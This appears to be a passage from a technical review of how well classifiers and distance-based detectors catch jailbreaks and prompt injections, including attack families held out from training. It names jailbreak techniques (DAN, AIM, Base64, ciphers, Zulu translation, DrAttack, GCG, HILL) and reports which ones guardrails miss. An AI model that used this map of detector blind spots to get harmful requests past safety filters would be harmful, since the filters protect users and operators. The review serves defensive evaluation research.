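| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
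| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded scores for the smallest Qwen model actually differ by 16.9 points. The gaps may also be slightly too small, because for some models Fomin chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the held-out datasets.

A separate test set can still overstate accuracy on unseen attacks if it comes from the same source as the training data. Six of the datasets had official test sets, which gave an AUROC of 0.997 on Llama. For one collection of injection attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the whole collection was left out of training. For another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

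### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can do well in cross-validation by learning where prompts come from. Fomin's collection has 17 datasets after two similar ones are merged. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so identifying the dataset is enough to label any prompt from those eleven correctly. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was correct 96.6% of the time using the sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% using the original embeddings, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

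Holding out a dataset can go wrong, as it did with emails. One dataset contained 10,000 harmless emails from Enron, and another, LLMail, contained about as many malicious ones. When the Enron emails were held out, the Llama classifier wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, compared with only 0.4% of Dolly, a held-out set of ordinary instructions. A likely reason is that most of the emails left in training were attacks.

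Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy still differed by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts. Fomin also identified 14 of the 50 most influential features on Llama as *shortcuts*, features whose weight in the classifier collapsed when a particular dataset was missing. Removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

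None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training a network to hide the source of its inputs. The changes in accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the embedding that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the source seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one kind of information damages the other.

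Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the whole category held out. The category's two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar embeddings, so training on one had helped the classifier with the other. Holding out both jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%. But this is poor evidence that the classifier can handle unseen jailbreaks, because some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in training.

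The classifier often missed attacks from a held-out dataset even when it had trained on a similar one. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Reading the embedding a few tokens later, at the end of the text that introduces the model's answer, raised the HarmBench figure to 65.0% but cut the LLMail figure from 71.4% to 29.1%. Where engineers read the embedding therefore affects which attacks a classifier misses.

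Fomin also tested a classifier that assigns each prompt to the nearer class by Mahalanobis distance, without flagging prompts far from both. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the linear classifier. It wrongly flagged 7.3% of Enron emails, fewer than the linear classifier's 17.4%, but caught only 34.0% of the LLMail attacks.

Source information can mislead researchers in the opposite direction when they test a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the attacks come from a new collection and the harmless prompts come from the collections used for fitting. If the embedding records the source, the attacks will lie further from the known inputs even if their technique is familiar, and the detector will score highly for recognising a new dataset. Harmless prompts from a new source would expose the mistake, because they would lie far away too.

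Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, show how much a detector's results depend on the test data. They trained RoBERTa on three public datasets and set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. Recall was 96% on new prompts from those datasets and 58% on a test that combined HarmBench with ordinary instructions from another source. HarmBench contains mostly plain requests, so a new jailbreak technique is unlikely to explain the drop in recall. On another test, where the harmless prompts deliberately included wording typical of attacks, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best overall score.

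### Holding out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out techniques instead of sources. They combined two collections containing 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and trained BERT to separate them. With random splits, recall was 98.3%. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time, trained BERT on the rest and tested it on the missing type.

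| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 96% | 0.99 |
| Superior model | Tells it to act as a more powerful model | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | Claims to unlock unrestricted access | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Tells it to act as if already jailbroken | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason to break the rules | 92% | 0.99 |

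Hawkins and colleagues point out that three of the types (superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking) belong to one larger group they call privilege escalation, so removing one left two closely related types in the training data. Ethical appeal was the most distinct type and had the lowest recall, and they conclude that a jailbreak is harder to detect the more its strategy differs from known ones. That is plausible, but there were only five types, and ethical appeal was also rare, with ten examples in their table of labelled types.

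The separation between types was also imperfect. Most of the jailbreaks had no type label, so Hawkins and colleagues trained classifiers to label them. The classifiers were a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a held-out type probably remained in training under another label. A prompt could also belong to several types. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the held-out tests, though accuracy of at least 99% suggests that the rate was low if most prompts were harmless by a wide margin, as in the original data.

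The high recall is weak support for premise 1 and may count against it. BERT learned to recognise known jailbreaks, so it could catch a missing type only if that type resembled the others. The jailbreaks did share a vocabulary, including the keywords "openai", "ethical" and "dan", the name of a well-known role-play character. Leaving these families out of training therefore did not make their prompts unfamiliar. Hawkins and colleagues also excluded random strings and prompts in other languages, the formats for which premise 1 is most likely to hold.

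### A near-perfect score on held-out families

Nayan and colleagues report an even better result for AdvGuard, their detector of attempts to extract system prompts. They held out each of four attack methods in turn. Recall was 99.90% for PLeak and 100% for the other three methods, a mean of 99.98%, and there were no false positives.

AdvGuard classifies groups of related queries rather than single prompts. It links each query to the most similar earlier query from the same user, if the two are similar enough. Linked queries form a group, and when a group grows unusually large or its members are unusually similar, a neural network classifies it. The network receives the strengths and arrangement of the links but not the words of the queries.

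The held-out methods are much less new than they sound. Each attack method produces many variations on the same kind of request, so its queries form large, strongly linked groups. The harmless data seem to have been mostly separate questions and instructions, such as school mathematics problems and film-review sentences, which Nayan and colleagues expected to stay unlinked or form small groups. A network could therefore separate attacks from harmless queries by recognising repeated rewording, whatever its purpose. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so only the attacks were new.

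A better comparison would include harmless users who repeat themselves, for example by asking for several revisions of a cover letter. Nayan and colleagues came closer in other tests that used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A simple rule that flagged groups whose similarities added up to at least 0.5 caught 99.91% of attack queries but also flagged 49.6% of harmless ones, evidently because similar queries were common in harmless conversations too.

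The full system did much better, with a recall of 98.0% and an FPR of 3.4% when all four attack methods were mixed into WildChat. One query in ten was an attack, so these rates imply that about 24% of the flagged queries were harmless. This test didn't hold out any attack method, but its harmless data were more realistic. The 99.98% figure is good evidence that the four methods leave similar traces, but it gives little reason to expect the same recall for a method that needs only one query, or whose queries don't resemble one another.

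### How outlier exposure can leak a family

*Outlier exposure* means training a detector with sample outliers so that it learns to place unfamiliar inputs far from the known classes. Engineers want a broad sample because it represents everything the detector might receive later. But a broad sample of internet prompts may well contain jailbreaks.

Suppose engineers expose a detector to 20,000 miscellaneous prompts and then test it on role-play jailbreaks. If 200 of those prompts are role-play jailbreaks, the detector has already seen that family, even if nobody labelled the 200 as attacks. Deleting role-play jailbreaks from the labelled attack data would leave these unlabelled ones in place. AdaptiveGuard's auxiliary data also need to be checked for examples of the attack families it is tested on.

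Leakage can be partial. If the sample includes harmless text in Base64, the detector can learn that Base64 itself is suspicious. Base64 jailbreaks would still be an unseen family, strictly speaking, but the detector would already have trained on their format. A language model that writes sample outliers can also reproduce techniques from jailbreaks in its training data.

Choosing a detector's settings using sample outliers can also inflate its score, and probably did in Lee and colleagues' image tests. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids a related problem by excluding one version of another detector, GradSafe, from its main results because that version needs jailbreak examples for adaptation. In a separate test, that version generalised poorly to attacks it had no examples of.

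The network that produces the embedding is harder to check. Llama's vast training text probably included published jailbreaks, and some features that Fomin extracted from it have labels such as "Dual-mode jailbreaks" and "Ignore safety". So the network may have been trained on an attack family even if the detector's builders collected no examples of it.

### A checklist for calling a family unseen

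1. **Name the technique.** Say whether the format or the strategy is new, and remove close variants from training, including the same method run with a different model.
2. **Search all the data by content.** This includes sample outliers and the prompts used to choose settings. Labels alone will miss examples that nobody marked as attacks.
3. **Trace each dataset to its source.** Two datasets with different names may draw on the same collection.
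4. **Remove copies.** Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Translated and reworded copies also need checking.
5. **Keep the family out of every design decision.** Akinrele and Gowda excluded their held-out data from feature design, model selection and threshold setting.
6. **Check the dates.** A technique published after the embedding network's training data were collected is a stronger test than an old one.
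7. **Keep the harmful requests the same.** Run them with and without the technique, so that a new subject doesn't pass for a new family.
8. **Hold out harmless data too.** Include harmless prompts from new sources and, where possible, in the same format as the attacks.
9. **Report each family separately.** Give the number of prompts and the realised FPR alongside recall, and repeat the training. When Akinrele and Gowda trained one detector on three different samples of the same data, its recall on their test with attack-like harmless prompts averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

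## How well distance detectors flag unseen attack families

The simplest way to test premise 2, that the embedding keeps a new family's difference as distance, is to use a fixed collection of attacks not designed to evade the detector. Two of the fullest tests of this kind seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did better than three other scores, catching about 95% of jailbreaks made with ten techniques. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found that it did worse than guessing on five of six collections of attacks. Much of the contradiction arises because the two groups counted different things as attacks.

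### AdaptiveGuard and ten jailbreak techniques

AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2 to classify prompts as safe or unsafe and to flag prompts that are far from both class means. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customers send short questions to a chatbot. The researchers therefore kept only the Aegis prompts under 100 characters, 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe. They trained the classifier on these 19,138 prompts and used them to compute the class means and covariance.

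For outlier exposure they added 17,176 prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a public collection of jailbreaks. Each prompt gets an *energy score* computed from the network's two class outputs, which is low when at least one output is large. Training pushed the score below one limit for the Aegis prompts and above another for the jailbreaks. The training objective does not include Mahalanobis distance, so training could affect the distances only by changing the embeddings.

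For the test, they took 1,050 other unsafe prompts from Aegis and rewrote each with one of ten techniques, 105 prompts per technique. Five techniques wrap the request in instructions or a story (AIM, DAN, Deep Inception, SmartGPT and a combination of two known tricks). Three involve ciphers or encodings (Base64, the Caesar cipher and Self Cipher), one translates the request into Zulu, and Code Chameleon embeds it in program code. The familiar inputs were 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts from Aegis, all in plain language. Flagging one of these counted as an error even if it was harmful, because the detector's task was to find unfamiliar prompts.

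With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, Mahalanobis distance flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks (recall), and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (precision). F1, an average of the two, was 96.1%. Yang and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with the energy score, the variance among repeated predictions, and the ratio of the prompt's likelihoods under two models. They give exact figures only for Mahalanobis distance and show the others in a chart. They report that the energy score and likelihood ratio had lower F1 at all three thresholds they tried. They picked the 99th percentile because it did best on the test prompts, so 96.1% is probably a little too high.

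The precision implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 familiar prompts, a rate of 3.5% compared with the nominal 1%. A rate above the nominal one is expected when the same prompts are used to fit the covariance and set the threshold. The paper doesn't report how many of the false alarms were safe prompts. If all 33 were, the detector flagged 10.5% of the safe prompts.

Yang and colleagues also don't report recall for each technique. Their overall recall of 95.5% corresponds to 1,003 detected jailbreaks, but they give the number as 992 when they reuse the flagged prompts in a later experiment, which would make recall 94.5%. By the lower count, the detector missed 58 jailbreaks. If all 58 had used the same technique, recall for that technique would have been only 45%. The misses were probably spread across techniques, because the later experiment used about 100 flagged prompts for each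 one.

### Were the ten techniques new to the detector?

The classifier had no labelled examples of the ten techniques, but the network also trained on jailbreak prompts from JailbreakV-28k. Yang and colleagues don't list the techniques in that collection or mention removing prompts that resemble the ten test techniques. AIM and DAN were in circulation by 2023, and JailbreakV-28k dates from 2024, so it could easily contain similar role-plays. The result can't count as detection of unseen families until somebody searches the 17,176 prompts for each technique. Retraining without those prompts would show how much the detector depends on outlier exposure.

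Length is another possible explanation. A prompt of under 100 characters has perhaps 25 tokens, whereas a role-play template can run to several hundred words. The paper doesn't specify whether the familiar test prompts were as short as the training prompts. If they were, a rule that flagged everything over 100 characters would have made no false alarms and caught nearly all the prompts with long templates. The embeddings could reflect length, because GPT-2 adds a signal for each token's position and the detector averages over all the tokens.

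Length is less likely to explain why Base64 and Zulu prompts are detected, since neither makes a short request very long, but their format is conspicuous. Detecting them supports premise 2 only in its easiest form, by showing that the embedding separates Zulu and encoded text from short English sentences. The test included no harmless Zulu or Base64, so it can't show that the distance has anything to do with an attack. Long harmless prompts would have been an equally useful comparison for the templates.

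### Learning from flagged prompts

When AdaptiveGuard finds an unfamiliar prompt, it uses the prompt to update its classifier. Yang and colleagues tested this separately for each technique, starting from the same trained network every time. They set aside 50 flagged jailbreaks for testing and fed in the rest one by one. The updates used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters.

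AdaptiveGuard took a median of two updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best defence rate, the share of the 50 test jailbreaks it flagged as unsafe. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, took a median of four. The jailbreak techniques AIM and SmartGPT took only two updates to learn, while Base64 and Zulu took longer, and the defence rate on them often levelled off lower. In a further test, one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten techniques in sequence and ended with a defence rate of 100% on each.

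Such fast learning is less surprising when the examples share a template, because after two AIM prompts a classifier can recognise the AIM wording without learning anything about the request inside it. The distance detector had flagged all the test jailbreaks, so the experiment didn't test learning from attacks the detector missed. Every prompt used for updating was a jailbreak, but in use some flagged prompts would be harmless. Somebody would have to check the labels before updating, because training on harmless prompts labelled "unsafe" would teach the guardrail to block similar ones.

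After updating, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 of 85% on the 954 familiar prompts, compared with 80% for the eight-billion-parameter LlamaGuard. If F1 refers to the unsafe class, as it usually does, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have an F1 of 80.3%, because about two thirds of the familiar prompts were unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 is only about five points higher than that. When Yang and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's parameters instead of using LoRA, the defence rate was 100% for every technique and F1 stayed between 80.0% and 80.1%, which strongly suggests that the classifier had begun to block almost everything. Updating with LoRA avoided this problem.

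### Trust The Typical: fitting on ordinary text

Ganguly and colleagues argue for a stronger version of premise 1, that all adversarial prompts must depart from ordinary language. On this view, a detector needs only a good model of safe text, and their detector, T3, does not model unsafe prompts. T3 should therefore flag a plain request for help with a crime, whereas AdaptiveGuard should treat the same request as familiar and leave it to the classifier.

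T3 embeds each prompt with three published text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales every embedding to length 1. It then replaces each embedding with four numbers that describe the prompt's neighbourhood:

1. Around every stored safe prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches as far as its k-th nearest stored neighbour. The first feature, *precision*, records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls.
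2. *Density* measures how many of the balls contain it.
3. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. *Recall* is the share of stored safe prompts inside that ball.
4. *Coverage* records whether the ball contains any stored safe prompt at all.

Precision and recall here are not the usual measures of the same names. Three encoders give twelve numbers. T3 models the distribution of these numbers on safe text with either a Gaussian mixture, which adds several Gaussians together, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. It gives high scores to prompts that fit the model poorly.

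The main fitting set had 40,000 texts from collections of ordinary instructions and conversations. Ganguly and colleagues say it contained nothing harmful, but their appendix lists hh-rlhf, a set of conversations from Anthropic, as a source. They also describe the supposedly safe half of hh-rlhf as full of toxic content. Some harmful requests may therefore have resembled texts in the fitting set, which would have lowered T3's scores.

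The table shows the better of T3's two versions on six collections of attacks, with the best rival guardrail and plain Mahalanobis distance for comparison.

| Collection | T3, AUROC | T3, reported FPR@95 | Best rival, AUROC | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 15.8% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45.4% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 58.5% | 0.89 | 0.41 |
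| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 59.0% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 78.5% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 81.4% | 0.84 | 0.23 |

T3 had the highest AUROC on two of the six. On the other four, supervised guardrails such as DuoGuard and LlamaGuard, or OpenAI's moderation service, scored higher.

The FPR@95 column probably has the wrong label. Ganguly and colleagues define it in the standard way, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But on OR-Bench, a collection of borderline prompts, they report 22.17% for a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts. That matches 133 of the toxic prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another test, 4.35% matches 2 of 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. The column therefore seems to give the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed when it let 95% of safe prompts through. On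 that reading, T3 at a false-positive rate of 5% caught 84% of AdvBench, 55% of JailbreakBench and only 19% of XSTest. The paper's headline claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives would then be about missed attacks.

### Few of these prompts are jailbreaks

AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of harmful requests in plain words, and JailbreakBench is built around 100 harmful instructions. These prompts use no attack technique, so they aren't a new attack family in the sense that matters for premise 1. T3's 84% on AdvBench shows that it can distinguish most blunt harmful requests from ordinary instructions. That is useful, but language models already refuse many of these requests, and a classifier trained on unsafe prompts can recognise them too.

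T3 did best on data even less like jailbreaks. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the SVM version had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. Several of these collections are made up of social-media posts, whereas the safe test prompts came from the same kinds of instruction data as the text used to fit the detector. A detector could therefore do well just by distinguishing social-media posts from instructions.

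OR-Bench avoids most of this problem, because its safe and toxic prompts come from one collection. T3 with the SVM, fitted on 3,500 of the safe prompts, had an AUROC of 0.93, so its success doesn't depend entirely on a change of source. Ganguly and colleagues also fitted detectors on the preferred answers in hh-rlhf and tested whether they flagged the rejected ones. Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The two kinds of answer sometimes differ by a single word, and the preferred ones were often toxic too, so this test would be hard for any detector.

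Two further tests do contain jailbreaks. One uses HILL, a technique that rephrases a harmful demand as a student's question, which makes it a good challenge for premise 1. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on 1,250 ordinary prompts from Dolly and tested it on 46 HILL prompts and 250 more from Dolly. AUROC was 0.98, and T3 apparently missed only two attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that HILL prompts express harmful intent in an atypical way. But the 46 prompts are also phrased alike, and the test included no harmless student questions about chemistry or medicine, so T3 may have flagged the prompts for their phrasing.

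The other test used WildGuardMix, where T3 had an AUROC of 0.89 on the human-labelled part, better than every rival tested. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as an attack if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial", so flagging a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak counted as a correct detection. T3 therefore got credit for detecting unusual style, which is what premise 2 is about, but an operator would regard some of those detections as false alarms.

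### A score that depends on the other prompts

Two of T3's four features depend on the other prompts being tested, so the same prompt can get different scores when tested with different prompts. Suppose 46 attacks use similar phrasing and their embeddings form a tight cluster. Each attack's nearest neighbours are then other attacks, so the ball that extends to those neighbours is small and contains no safe prompts. If one of those attacks were tested among ordinary requests instead, its nearest neighbours would be ordinary requests and its ball would be larger. The ball might then contain many safe prompts, which would make the attack look more typical.

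Ganguly and colleagues measured how much these features contribute, but they tested on toxic text rather than jailbreaks. With all four features, the reported FPR@95 was about 1–2%. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the other prompts, it rose to about 20–35%. AUROC fell less, from at least 0.997 to between 0.95 and 0.97.

An operator who scores each prompt on its own would have to use the weaker version. Comparing each prompt with recent traffic would restore the other two features, but one user's result would then depend on other users' prompts. The test results carry over to such a system only if its traffic resembles the test batches, and attacks are far rarer in real traffic than in those batches.

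### Why Mahalanobis distance wins in one paper and fails in the other

The two Mahalanobis detectors have the same formula and little else in common.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ganguly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2, trained on safe prompts, unsafe prompts and jailbreaks | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, as published |
| Fitted data | Safe and unsafe prompts | Supposedly safe text only |
| Variety of fitted data | One collection, all under 100 characters | Several collections of instructions and conversations |
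| Attacks in the test | Ten disguises, many of them conspicuous | Mostly undisguised harmful requests |
| A plain harmful request counts as | Familiar | An attack |

The last row matters most because a short distance for a blunt request to build a weapon counts as a success in Yang and colleagues' test and a failure in Ganguly and colleagues'. A detector that assigned short distances to such requests and long distances to Base64 inputs would do well in the first test and badly in the second.

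This explains a low score but not one below chance. An AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench means that a random harmful request was usually closer to the centre of the safe data than a random safe prompt was. This is probably because the safe collections mix many tasks and writing styles, so their embeddings spread widely. AdvBench requests are much more uniform, and if their embeddings fall near the middle of that spread, the detector rates them as unusually familiar.

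A small difference in spread is enough to push the AUROC far below 0.5. Take a Gaussian class with 1,024 coordinates, the size of the embeddings that Ganguly and colleagues plotted. Its members have an average squared distance of 1,024 from the class mean, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose harmful requests have the same mean but 10% less variance in every direction. Their average squared distance is about 922, so the detector usually ranks them as closer than the class's own members, and the AUROC is only about 0.05. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, but the example shows how a small difference in variance can have a large effect when embeddings have many coordinates.

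The poor results do not seem to come from using a single class mean, even though safe text probably forms several clusters with gaps between them. On the same embeddings, a Gaussian mixture with eight clusters had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, the same as the single Gaussian. A nearest-neighbour score, which needs no mean, had an AUROC of 0.42 on AdvBench and 0.22 on BeaverTails. Harmful requests in those sets were generally closer to their nearest stored safe prompt than new safe prompts were. In these embeddings, premise 2 fails for plain harmful requests, whichever of these methods is used to measure distance.

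Results within *Trust The Typical* also depend heavily on the fitting data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 in an illustration with 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca and 2,000 toxic ones, but scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on the paper's six toxicity collections with the mixed fitting set. The Gaussian-mixture baseline scored below chance on most of the attack collections but reached 0.75 on OR-Bench, where the safe prompts used for fitting resembled the toxic ones in style. Even the simple detectors were nearly perfect when the safe text was mathematics problems and the unfamiliar text covered subjects such as philosophy or cooking. Enlarging the encoder from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters helped less, raising the Gaussian mixture's range on the toxicity collections from 0.62–0.73 to 0.69–0.84.

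Training the network on the task probably matters as well. Ren and colleagues' voice-assistant experiment showed how much this training can improve Mahalanobis distance, and AdaptiveGuard's network also benefited from outlier exposure. Neither Yang's group nor Ganguly's changed the network, the fitted classes and the attacks one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the conflict.

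### Evidence from models that accept images

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* tests the choice of features more directly. Its detector, LoD, protects models that accept an image along with text. LoD first trains a simple classifier on each layer of the protected model to estimate how unsafe the input appears at that layer, using 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs that include no jailbreaks. It keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate and represents each input as a short list of probabilities, one from each of those layers.

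An *auto-encoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns the usual pattern of these probabilities from 320 safe inputs. A new input that it rebuilds badly is suspicious. This is a one-class detector, but it measures reconstruction error instead of distance to a mean.

The test used five published attacks on three models. Some attacks visibly altered the text or image, and others made small calculated changes to the image. AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every attack on every model. When the experimenters kept the same attacks but replaced the safe test images and questions with another collection, MM-Vet2, the three models' average AUROCs fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest single result was 0.891. The near-perfect scores therefore depended partly on which safe inputs the test used, though the second set of results is still strong.

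The experimenters then gave the auto-encoder the model's raw internal values instead of the safety probabilities. Average AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, below chance on all three models. Only the features had changed, not the unfamiliar attacks or the one-class approach. This is good evidence that the choice of features can cause the kind of failure seen in Ganguly and colleagues' baselines, although the models and the detector were different.

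However, LoD succeeds for a different reason than premise 1. On average, the attacked inputs had probabilities between those of safe inputs and those of plain unsafe ones, so the disguise had only partly hidden the unsafe request from the model. LoD detected the remaining traces of known unsafe content, using features from classifiers trained on unsafe examples. LoD could miss an attack that left no such traces, however unusual it was in other ways.

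### Supervised classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

Distance detectors are worth using only if ordinary classifiers do worse on the same attacks. Classifiers can fail badly. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on sentence embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts, then tested the best one on three attack families absent from the training data. This classifier blocks a prompt if it estimates the probability of harm to be at least 0.25.

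| Family | Prompts | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (an optimised string of characters added to a request) | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64, decoded first | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack (a request split up inside a harmless-looking template) | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Reflex-Guard's preprocessing step has rules for all three families, so its builders knew about these attacks even though they were new to the classifier. The rules greatly improved detection of Base64 attacks, of which the classifier caught only 7% without decoding. It could not read the encoded requests and, unlike a distance detector, had no mechanism for flagging unreadable text.

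Detection of DrAttack rose from 0% to 100% because Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold after seeing the scores. They report that the lower threshold produced no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. If so, the classifier had separated the family perfectly and only the threshold was wrong. But their figures conflict. They put most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. They also give 0.027 as the highest score of any harmless prompt, yet the classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.25 implies about 120 false alarms on the harmless test prompts. The classifier clearly failed at the default threshold, but these conflicts make it doubtful that lowering the threshold fixes the problem.

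A missed attack is worse when its score is near zero than when it is near the threshold, because nothing prompts the operator to check it. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. They trained classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others, with 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones. The classifiers that need the least computation rely mainly on how often words and short strings of characters occur. They caught 94–96% of attacks when all nine collections were split at random, but only 6% to 27% on the held-out collections, where 2,307 of the malicious prompts (72.2%) were confidently labelled benign.

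Networks that process words in context did better. DeBERTa caught 48% and Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, caught 67%. A third network, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5%, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to its ability to recognise the intent behind an attack. However, judging from its precision and accuracy, it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Mamba was trained separately, with roughly 510,000 examples in the final phase, and its training data may have included prompts from the held-out collections.

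These failures don't show that distance detectors are better than trained classifiers. Hawkins and colleagues' BERT classifier did well on held-out jailbreak types, and Fomin's linear classifier beat a Mahalanobis-distance classifier on held-out datasets.

Majhi and colleagues' result shows why a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Their pipeline passes a prompt to a larger network when a smaller classifier is unsure, but most of the missed attacks were never passed on. A distance test could in principle send those prompts to the larger network. But the held-out collections included AdvBench and HarmBench, and Ganguly and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline rated the plain requests in both as *more* typical than ordinary safe text. A distance test using the same embeddings as that baseline would have left many of the same attacks undetected.

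## Unfamiliar but harmless inputs, thresholds and false alarms

Premise 3 is that ordinary traffic stays inside the threshold. A distance detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, but an operator wants to block harmful inputs, and an input can be unfamiliar or harmful without being both.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A request for a pasta recipe | A blunt request for help with a burglary |
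| **Unfamiliar** | A question about a chest scan, sent to a detector fitted to everyday photographs | A harmful request in Base64 |

A detector that measured unfamiliarity perfectly would accept both inputs in the top row and flag both in the bottom row. Accepting the burglary request does little damage, since other defences handle plain requests. Flagging the question about the scan is a false alarm, and a more accurate measure of unfamiliarity would make that false alarm more likely.

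Many tests, including Yang and colleagues' test of AdaptiveGuard, contain no inputs that are both unfamiliar and harmless.

### Does distance measure unfamiliarity?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a distance detector can misjudge whether an input is unfamiliar, regardless of whether it is harmful. The detector tests whether a network's features (its internal numbers for an input) are far from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from a new source. The two tests give different results when the network never learned what separates the new inputs from the old ones.

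In one experiment, an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, so its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. A guardrail trained only to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones could similarly fail to learn features that distinguish new kinds of prompts from familiar ones.

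To estimate how well any distance measure could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have these labels. On a hard collection of unfamiliar images, the classifier's error was over 5% even with features from the largest network they tried. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

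Mahalanobis distance fell well short of that ceiling, largely because many directions in the features were irrelevant. Keeping only the directions most useful for detecting a given collection raised AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made others harder to detect. This is a problem for detectors that measure distance in a few coordinates, because engineers have to choose those coordinates before they know what the next attack looks like.

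Training with sample outliers has a similar weakness. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier exposure also reduced a classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. A guardrail with the same problem would get worse at classifying prompts that were only slightly unusual.

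A perfect model of the familiar data would not solve the problem either. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A detector that models the familiar inputs exactly flags points far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855, while one that flags only points far to the right has an AUROC of 0.921. The second detector does better because it uses information about where the unfamiliar inputs are, which a model of familiar inputs doesn't contain.

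Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The one language experiment tested scores based on a classifier's uncertainty, not distance. Still, the argument applies to any network that learns only what its training task requires. It is also consistent with the earlier result that many harmful requests scored as unusually typical by Mahalanobis distance on a general-purpose text encoder.

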